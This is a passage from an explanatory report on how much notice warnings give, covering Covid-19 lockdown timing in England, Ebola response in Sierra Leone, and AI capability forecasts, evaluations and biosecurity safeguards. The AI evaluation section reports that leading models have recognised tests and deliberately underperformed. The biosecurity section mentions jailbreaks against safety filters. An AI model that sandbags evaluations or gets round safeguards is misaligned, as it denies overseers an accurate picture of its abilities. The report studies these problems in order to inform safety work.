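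If deaths had also fallen by 74 percent, about 34,000 lives would have been saved and 12,000 people would still have died, less than half the 25,600 deaths that Knock and colleagues estimated. Care homes may explain much of the gap. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths fall in proportion to cases everywhere, but they acknowledge that the measures would have worked less well in care homes. Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising during the lockdown. In a rough calculation where care-home deaths, 28 percent of the total, stay the same and other deaths fall by a factor of 3.8, about 23,000 people still die. Fewer infections outside care homes would have meant fewer outbreaks inside, so deaths there would presumably have fallen too, but by less than elsewhere.

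Other models give similar results. Arnold and colleagues cite one in which acting a week earlier cut British deaths by 72 percent, and an American one in which it cut deaths by 54 percent.

Arnold and colleagues also estimate that acting a week earlier would have halved the time England needed in full lockdown, from 69 days to 35. Cases fell slowly, at about 4 percent a day, so starting from a peak almost four times lower would have saved about a month. In the formula for a warning's value, more notice would then both raise s(T) and lower C, the cost of acting. Starting a hurricane evacuation earlier does not reduce its cost in this way.

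### Ebola in Sierra Leone

Ebola spread more slowly, so a week was worth less. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (Kellerborg, Brouwer and van Baal, 2020) models the epidemic in Sierra Leone, where a United Nations mission began a large effort in October 2014 to isolate patients and bury the dead safely. Starting four weeks earlier would have prevented about 8,800 deaths and saved $203 million. The number of deaths prevented is very uncertain, with half of the simulations giving between 3,800 and 16,300. The model also includes unreported cases, so its death figures are not comparable with official counts.

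Kellerborg and colleagues conclude that the earlier start would have halved both the costs and the loss of health. But they put the total cost of the epidemic at $635 million, which makes the cost saving closer to a third. They also cite another model in which the response had to start five weeks earlier to halve the size of the outbreak.

The $203 million is a poor measure of what the lives were worth. Almost all of it is the future output of the people who died, about $23,000 per death, whereas US agencies would count about $10 million per death.

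The three economists then moved the start of the response earlier one day at a time, up to eight weeks. In this simpler version of the model, starting three weeks earlier saved $150 million, four weeks $182 million and five weeks $207 million. The fifth week added 78 percent as much as the fourth, and later weeks added even less. For Covid-19 in England, by comparison, each week adds about a quarter as much as the one before.

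If the constant-factor rule held exactly, the Ebola figures would imply a doubling time of about 20 days. Four weeks would then cover about 1.4 doublings, and Covid-19 in England went through that many in five days. The value of a warning depends on how many doublings it covers, so a four-week warning is hard to value without knowing the epidemic's growth rate.

The quality of the response also matters. Starting the response one day earlier would have prevented about 500 cases in Sierra Leone, while getting each patient to hospital one day sooner would have prevented about 3,700. Getting patients to hospital a day sooner may have been much harder, because a day was a large part of the time they took to get there. Even so, a health service with extra notice might do better to prepare ambulances and beds than to start the same slow response a few days earlier.

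### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

Knock and colleagues' estimate became a political issue in November 2025, when the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 reported on decision-making by the country's four governments. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, wrote in the *Module 2 Report* that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The Inquiry got the figure of 23,000 by subtracting 25,600 from 48,600.

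The Inquiry's summary went further and said that modelling "has established" this. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. More importantly, he reported, the summary credited the 23,000 lives to an earlier mandatory lockdown, but Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that the scenario also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

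In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because that finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

Arnold and colleagues' growth rates suggest that the benefit of acting a week earlier depends heavily on which measures come earlier. Moving both sets of measures removes a week in which cases grew by 21 percent a day, which would cut total cases by 74 percent. Moving only the lockdown removes a week in which the voluntary measures had already slowed growth to about 6 percent a day, so total cases would fall by roughly a third to two-fifths. If Knock and colleagues' model behaves similarly, a lockdown on 16 March would have saved far fewer than 23,000 people unless the voluntary measures had also come earlier.

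### Would infections have fallen anyway?

A deeper objection is that infections may have peaked before the lockdown began. The dispute is about R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above one and shrink when it is below. Knock and colleagues estimate that R in England fell from 2.8 at first to 0.68 midway through the lockdown, and that only national lockdowns consistently brought it below one.

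In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model to test this. In the original, the trend in transmission could change only at 12 dates, which Knock and colleagues had matched to government announcements and interventions. Wood and Wit let it change smoothly at any time and corrected two of the assumed delays in the course of the disease. In their version, R was probably below one some days before each of England's first two lockdowns. They conclude that the model provides "no sound basis" for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates.

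Evidence from deaths supports the same conclusion. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* infers the dates of infection from the dates of deaths and finds that infections were already falling before the lockdown, with R below one. People who die of Covid-19 usually do so about three weeks after infection. Yet deaths and the number of patients in intensive care had both peaked by 10 April, only 18 days after the lockdown announcement, according to Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*.

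In defence of the models, Knock and colleagues note that other British studies also found that only lockdowns brought R below one, and that they combined many kinds of data to avoid depending on any single source. Arnold and colleagues argue that an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people are still susceptible. Their argument rules out immunity as the cause of the slowdown, but not the possibility that people started avoiding one another without being ordered to.

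Arnold and colleagues' own dates suggest that some did. Growth slowed only three to six days after the voluntary measures, whereas the decline began 10 to 14 days after the lockdown. The first delay looks too short, because most people with Covid-19 who need hospital treatment take a week or more to become that ill. If both changes took 10 to 14 days to appear in the figures, the first slowdown began between 6 and 13 March, before the government asked the general public to keep apart.

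Wood and Wit's criticism of the estimates is stronger than their own account of what happened. They list many features the model leaves out, such as infections caught in hospital, and accept that most of these also affect their own results. They also say their finding does not mean lockdowns had no effect.

Even if the critics are right about R, acting earlier could still have saved many lives. If voluntary measures were enough to turn the epidemic around, introducing them a week earlier would have prevented a week of rapid growth with much less disruption than a lockdown. But people might not have responded as strongly on 9 March as on 16 March, when they had seen more deaths at home and another week of news from Italy. If fear drove the change in behaviour, the government could not simply have made it happen earlier.

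The same doubt applies more strongly to the estimate of 132,800 deaths after a week's delay. It assumes that people would have kept mixing as before while hospitals filled. Many would probably have stayed at home, as English households with no flood warning still carried their belongings upstairs when they saw the water rising.

### Second waves and costs

The 23,000 figure also covers only deaths up to 1 July 2020. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's pandemic total of 227,000 deaths.

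Critics point to Czechia, which locked down a week before the UK and had a very small first wave. Spiked's *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) reports that the virus returned in October and about 43,000 Czechs eventually died. That is equivalent to about 258,000 deaths in a population the size of the UK's, more than the UK recorded. UnHerd (2025) cites Sweden, which relied mainly on voluntary measures and had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe.

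Czechia's experience shows that a country can waste an early success, but early action can still have value because postponing an infection often helps. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 percent during the first wave, partly because treatment improved. Someone who caught the virus that summer instead of in March 2020 was about a fifth less likely to die, and someone who avoided it until they were vaccinated, which became possible in December, was safer still. Sweden is better evidence about which measures are necessary than about when to start them.

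The value of an earlier lockdown also depends on what it costs. Wood and colleagues estimate that the UK's Covid-19 measures cost £1 trillion or more in total and saved at most 3 million years of life. That is over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times the £30,000 per year of life that the health service usually pays for a new drug. At £30,000 per year of life, saving 23,000 people is worth about £7 billion if each death loses ten years of life. At the US figure of $10 million per life, it is worth $230 billion.

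Whether to act a week earlier depends on how much the extra week would add to the cost, which these totals don't show. If Arnold and colleagues are right that an earlier lockdown could have ended after 35 days, it would probably have cost less overall. But with fewer people immune, cases could have started growing again sooner, and a second lockdown would have offset some of the saving.

### "A lost month"

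The UK had more than a week's notice. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been very concerned about events in Wuhan since about 8 January 2020. On 21 January he emailed Jeremy Farrar, the director of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. According to Hallett, the signs were clear once scientists realised that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread abroad. The response should then have sped up, but it did not. She called February 2020 "a lost month".

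Prime Minister Boris Johnson spent the school holiday in the middle of that month at a country house. The Morning Star reported that the Inquiry found no sign that anyone briefed him on the virus to any significant extent while he was there. He did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. According to openDemocracy, when counsel asked Martin Reynolds, one of Johnson's senior officials, why the prime minister had received no updates for ten days, Reynolds could not recall.

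By 27 February, SAGE had discussed a "reasonable worst case" in which 80 percent of the population caught the virus and 1 percent of those people died. In a country of about 67 million, that is more than 500,000 deaths. The lockdown came 25 days later, which is long enough for infections growing at 21 percent a day to multiply more than a hundredfold.

In February, the UK could test few people, so nobody knew how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says it became clear only by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. The BBC reported that government scientists had also advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. Johnson's former chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, rejected the Inquiry's account and said the experts had "advised us to do almost nothing".

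Their advice is a reasonable defence for not closing the country in February, but a weaker one for not preparing. A lockdown is extremely expensive, so its r is relatively low and a government needs a high probability of disaster before imposing one. Buying tests, expanding contact tracing and planning how a lockdown would work cost far less, and a worst case of half a million deaths justified them even if it was unlikely. Hallett found that all four governments had failed to plan for a lockdown and that their system for testing and tracing was inadequate. She said that if they had introduced the voluntary restrictions earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary.

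The UK's delay reduced T in the formula, because officials spent time deciding that could have been used to protect people. It did not reduce a, the chance that people act on a warning, since the government did eventually act and most people complied. By 23 March, London's intensive care units were on course to fill within ten days, according to the findings quoted by the World Socialist Web Site.

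Lack of information cannot explain the delays in the autumn. By then the UK had far more tests, better data and a long-standing prediction of a second wave, yet England did not lock down again until 5 November. Hallett called the repeated failures "inexcusable" and said that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the longer one unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and introduced a two-week lockdown on 23 October, 18 days later. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks, and its cases grew more slowly that autumn without a nationwide lockdown.

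## AI forecasts and capability tests: how much notice they give

A warning about a dangerous AI capability has to come before anything has gone wrong, so developers look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If the danger is a model that can break into a company's network without help, a precursor might be the ability to exploit a flaw in a single program. A model that passes a test for the precursor isn't yet dangerous, but its developer knows to start preparing safeguards. The lead time is the time from then until some model can break into a network without help.

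### The gap after a precursor

The plan works only if a measurable precursor exists and testers notice it before the dangerous capability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers have little evidence for either assumption.

Suppose a developer tests its newest model at the start of every quarter, and a precursor to a dangerous capability appears in late January. The April test detects the precursor. If the dangerous capability arrives in November, the developer has seven months' notice. If it arrives in March, the April test detects both at once, and the developer gets no notice. If a new model acquires both at the same time, even daily testing would give no notice. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen when a common cause produces both, such as a breakthrough in training or a better way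 of getting existing models to perform.

The condition for a useful warning is much like the one for tsunamis:

**wait for the next test + time to run it + time to prepare safeguards < gap**

A developer with no advance warning of a dangerous capability can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could protect against misuse in principle, if the testers are thorough and nobody steals the model. It protects less well against a model that might cause harm without anyone directing it to, because the harm could begin during training or while the company is using the model internally. Withholding the model also gives the public little extra time if a competitor is about to release something similar.

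### How thin testing hides danger

Tests can also fail to detect a capability that an AI already has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled mathematically how much this reduces notice. They put danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and let the true level rise as AI improves. Testers cannot see the true level, so they run many tests aimed at different levels and use the highest level that any test has detected as their estimate.

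The model assumes that a test aimed above the true level always fails, so the estimate is never too high. It will be too low whenever the hardest relevant tests miss something. How much too low depends on the detection rate, d, which is roughly the number of successful detections to expect per level of danger. Once the true level has risen x levels past a threshold, the chance that every test has missed the crossing is e^(−d × x). The chance that testers know about it is therefore

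**1 − e^(−d × x)**

If the rate d is the same at every level, the estimate eventually averages about 1/d levels below the truth. It is about half a level too low when d is 2 and two levels too low when d is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues compare a stronger and a weaker set of tests, with a danger threshold at level 5. The stronger set has four times the detection rate of the weaker one, and the paper's results match rates of 2 and 0.5. They then cut both rates to 0.1 above level 6 to represent testers who lacked the resources to design harder tests.

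| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay when testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, same rate at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 levels |
| Weaker, same rate at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 levels |
| Stronger, thin above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 levels |
| Weaker, thin above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 levels |

With less testing, the weaker tests' average delay falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27, but only because many late detections become misses, which the average leaves out.

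The estimate of danger is affected even more. At these rates, by the time the true level reached 10, the stronger tests would give an average estimate of 6.4 and the weaker ones 5.4. Anyone following the results would think that progress had stalled. Bova and colleagues make a similar point about a government that sees capabilities level off after funding for new tests has run out, and cannot tell whether AI progress or testing has slowed.

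The same expression also estimates h, the share of events for which a warning comes in time. With the precursor at level 5 and the dangerous capability at level 7, the weaker tests would detect the precursor in time in 63 percent of cases if their rate stayed the same, but in only 45 percent if testing became sparser above level 6. For the stronger tests, the figures are 98 and 88 percent.

Developers who tested only for the dangerous level would see no trend leading up to it. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, the average delay in detecting the crossing rose by about one level. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and harder ones. They also expect competition to reduce spending on tests over time. When they simulated this, the tests worked well at first but failed just past the threshold, after people had had time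 to start trusting them.

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured d for a real set of tests, and Bova and colleagues found d hard to infer from published evaluations. Real tests can also raise false alarms, which the model assumes don't happen.

### Why tests miss

One ordinary reason for a low detection rate is weak elicitation, which means that testers do not get the best performance out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in only 5 percent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71 percent of cases on a single attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts.

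GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and developers train newer ones to use tools from the start. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might make elicitation easier, though they called the prediction very uncertain. The example shows how large the error can be, but it is weak evidence of the error's typical size today.

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Bova and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, observed leading models doing this in 2024. Testers can try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model further on examples of the task. This might work for known types of software flaw, but nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Testers may also never look for some dangerous abilities because nobody has thought of them.

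Even a good test becomes less useful as models improve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. Testers are also short of time. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, needs at least one to two weeks to fully evaluate one model and skips some releases. In 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models METR had not measured.

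Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Developers who treat a model's failures as proof of safety will miss more dangerous abilities than they expect.

### Converting the gap into months

To plan, a developer needs to know the gap in months. One way to estimate it is to use METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

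If D is the doubling time, the time until models reach a given threshold is

**D × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)**

A time horizon four times the present level is two doublings away, or about seven months at the current rate. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would be four months away. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026), so the same gap would have given about 14 months' notice.

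Testing delays reduce each of these figures by the same amount. If a developer tests every three months and a precursor appears just after a test, the developer can't detect it until the next test is finished, which takes two weeks to run.

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Notice left after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 10.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.7 months |
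| 2 months | 4 months | 0.5 months |

When the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to two, the gap shrinks by less than half, but the usable notice almost disappears. The developer could recover some of that notice by testing more often or using better tests. If one level in Bova and colleagues' model corresponded to one doubling, which is only a guess, the weaker tests' average delay of 1.5 levels would use up 5.4 months of the 7.2-month gap.

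A two-month doubling time would require progress to become 1.8 times as fast as it is now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is already progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research further, developers will have less notice of whatever comes next.

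### How reliable is the measure?

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizon estimates too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That equals 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress, so a threshold that seemed 7 months away could be 3 months away or more than 11.

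The estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for a warning. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and was using estimates for the others. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the dangerous level had been 48 hours, the central estimate would have put the model two doublings below it, while the upper end of the interval would have put the model already past it.

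The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so the assumption is wrong in that range. Models could therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to what METR had assumed, which is mildly reassuring because today's horizons are much longer.

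A more basic objection is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 corresponds to about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the difference in time could be larger.

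If a dangerous project involves the same kind of messy work, alerts based on METR's scale will come much too early. This may matter less for hacking, since an attacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures of AI ability since 2024, but notes that AI may not have improved as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. A developer would therefore be unwise to use one doubling time for every danger.

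### How forecasts have scored

Developers can also get notice from forecasts, without waiting for a model to pass a precursor test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

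| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average for experts and superforecasters) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
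| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Most of these misses reflect the same acceleration, so they are less independent than they look. Todd says many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

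Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. But the date a capability arrives matters more for a warning about misuse, since a single attacker can use a model long before most businesses have adopted it. Few of the scored forecasts directly concern dangerous abilities, although AI also reached its level of performance on a virology test earlier than forecasters expected.

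Public predictions by company leaders look worse. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and consists of the boldest public claims. A prediction that comes true a few months late also counts as a miss, so this record is compatible with Todd's rule of thumb.

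Forecasters who notice that they have underestimated the pace of progress can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. They used new, harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but by that measurement her original forecast was close and her revision was far too high.

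Sarma and colleagues think it is too early to say how well calibrated AI forecasts are, because so few questions about advanced AI have been settled. The forecasts also change quickly. Researchers' median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. More recently, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts for AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most optimistic member of the group had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, but in November 2026 all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027.

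### When the forecast is late

A forecast that predicts a capability too late does the most damage when people schedule their preparations around it. Suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards for a capability expected when the time horizon reaches four times its present length. If the developer relies on the old doubling time of seven months, it will expect the capability in 14 months and start work in eight. If the doubling time is actually 3.6 months, the capability will arrive in 7.2 months, before the work has begun. Had the developer started immediately, it would have finished the safeguards more than a month before the capability arrived.

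Forecasters have recently faced this kind of change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster still using the historical figure in 2025 would have expected a fourfold increase to take 14 months, rather than the nine it would take at the 2025 rate.

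A forecast that is too early also has a cost, because the developer pays for safeguards before it needs them. The right balance between the two errors depends on the loss-to-cost ratio, r. If r is 5, the developer should start preparing once there is a one-in-five chance that the capability will arrive within the six months that preparation takes. If it waits until the chance is 50 percent, it will start too late, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

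For this to work, forecasters have to give honest ranges as well as central estimates. Todd gave ranges with his formal forecasts, and two of the five outcomes fell outside them, both because AI had advanced much faster than he thought possible. Someone planning around forecasts like these should probably allow for dates earlier than the stated range.

### What companies and laws require

AI companies' safety policies allow for a gap between the warning sign and the danger. Barnett and Thiergart found that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly discussed this safety buffer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depended on one implicitly. Google DeepMind then added its alert threshold in version 2.0 of its framework. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can revise them.

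Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by their existing models. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. They also commit to running lighter tests at set points during a model's development. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

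California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess them. The companies choose the thresholds, and the law does not require them to predict when a model will cross one. METR's guide for AI company staff also covers New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which apply to developers of the most advanced models.

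SB 53 requires developers to review their published frameworks at least once a year. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

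## AI and biology: forecasts, tests and safeguards

In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI warned within a day of each other that their models might soon be able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Both companies strengthened their safeguards within five months. Researchers have since tested some of the same models in a laboratory experiment, so this warning can be traced from the first forecasts to the response and compared with evidence of what the models could do.

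### What experts think the risk is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for various hypothetical AI abilities and precautions.

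| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards and DNA-order screening are in place | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3 percent a year means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5 percent means one every 67 years. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

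The 0.4 percent should be compared with 1.25 percent, not 1.5, because the experts considered precautions only in the influenza scenarios. By their estimates, the precautions remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. But the experts assumed strong precautions. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would also have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

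The 1.5 percent should also be read with care because it is conditional on AI having passed the virology test by early 2026, which most of the experts thought unlikely. They may have assumed that any model able to pass so soon would be dangerous in other ways too. If so, the extra risk does not come from the tested ability alone.

### The virology test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure troubleshooting, or working out why a laboratory experiment failed and how to fix it. Biosecurity researchers have long thought that the difficulty of troubleshooting helps stop amateurs from making pathogens. The test has 279 questions, of which 172 include images.

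According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the same questions.

Because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Other tests of the same model were less alarming. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI decided that o3 did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

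### A forecast that gave no notice

Most of the Institute's respondents expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio made the comparison and found that o3 had reached this level by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Precautions planned for the start of 2030 would have been more than four and a half years late.

Respondents could have seen part of the trend. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold over that period.

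However, some of the most useful evidence was not public. At about the time of the survey, OpenAI was testing the biological abilities of its research tool, deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. Outside experts were forecasting when AI would reach a level that a model inside OpenAI may already have been close to.

The test also came late. According to its announcement, public models had overtaken individual virologists many months before the researchers could confirm it. Even a perfect forecast of the next result would have given less warning than it seemed to, because models had already had the capability for months when the result came out.

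### How much notice the companies had

Anthropic issued its first public warning in July 2023, long before the survey. It said in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* that biological risks from AI might become real in two to three years. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the US Senate the same range that month, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

The companies gave more specific warnings in system cards, or safety reports, published in February 2025. On 24 February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic requires these once it can no longer rule out that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. On 25 February, OpenAI's *Deep research* system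 card described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them at the High threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warned that the threshold might be near | 24 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Applied stronger safeguards | 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | 17 July 2025, with ChatGPT agent |
| Time between them | 2.9 months | 4.7 months |

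Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards before they were sure these were needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required the protections, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

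The intervals in the table are therefore the time the companies had to prepare. This is not quite the same as lead time, because nobody knows when, or whether, harm would have followed. Unlike tsunami forecasters, the companies could also extend the interval, by postponing a release until the safeguards were ready.

Three months was enough for Anthropic partly because it had started preparing long before. Its 2023 warning already described filters for dangerous biological information, and by February 2025 it reported significant progress towards ASL-3. It then practised on its existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by paying outside researchers to look for jailbreaks that would defeat the new filters. OpenAI tried early versions of its safeguards on o3 and used what it learned to fix problems in its human review of suspicious requests. A developer that started only in February 2025 might have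 needed much longer.

Anthropic had 22 months of warning, counting from July 2023 to its activation of ASL-3. Its forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026, and the activation came two months before that period began. The forecast looks far better than the expert survey, but it is only weak evidence of skill, because Anthropic both made the forecast and decided when to act on it.

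### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers. They block a narrow range of information, which at first covered only biological weapons. The company says these filters inevitably block some legitimate requests and add "moderate" computing costs. Vetted organisations can obtain exemptions.

OpenAI's approach affects more of ordinary biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company's models should give the public general explanations of subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, but withhold detailed steps. A student troubleshooting a harmless experiment may therefore get less help than the model could provide. The company also monitors for suspicious biological requests, can suspend accounts, and may notify the police in the worst cases. It planned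 to give vetted institutions fuller access.

Neither document reports how many legitimate requests the safeguards block or what the lost help is worth, so C in the formula remains unknown. This loss also lasts longer than the disruption from most protective actions for natural hazards. An evacuation ends when the wave has passed, but a filter checks every request until the developer decides that the model is safe without it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The longer it takes to establish whether a model is below the threshold, the more help users lose to a false alarm.

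### Models outside the safeguards

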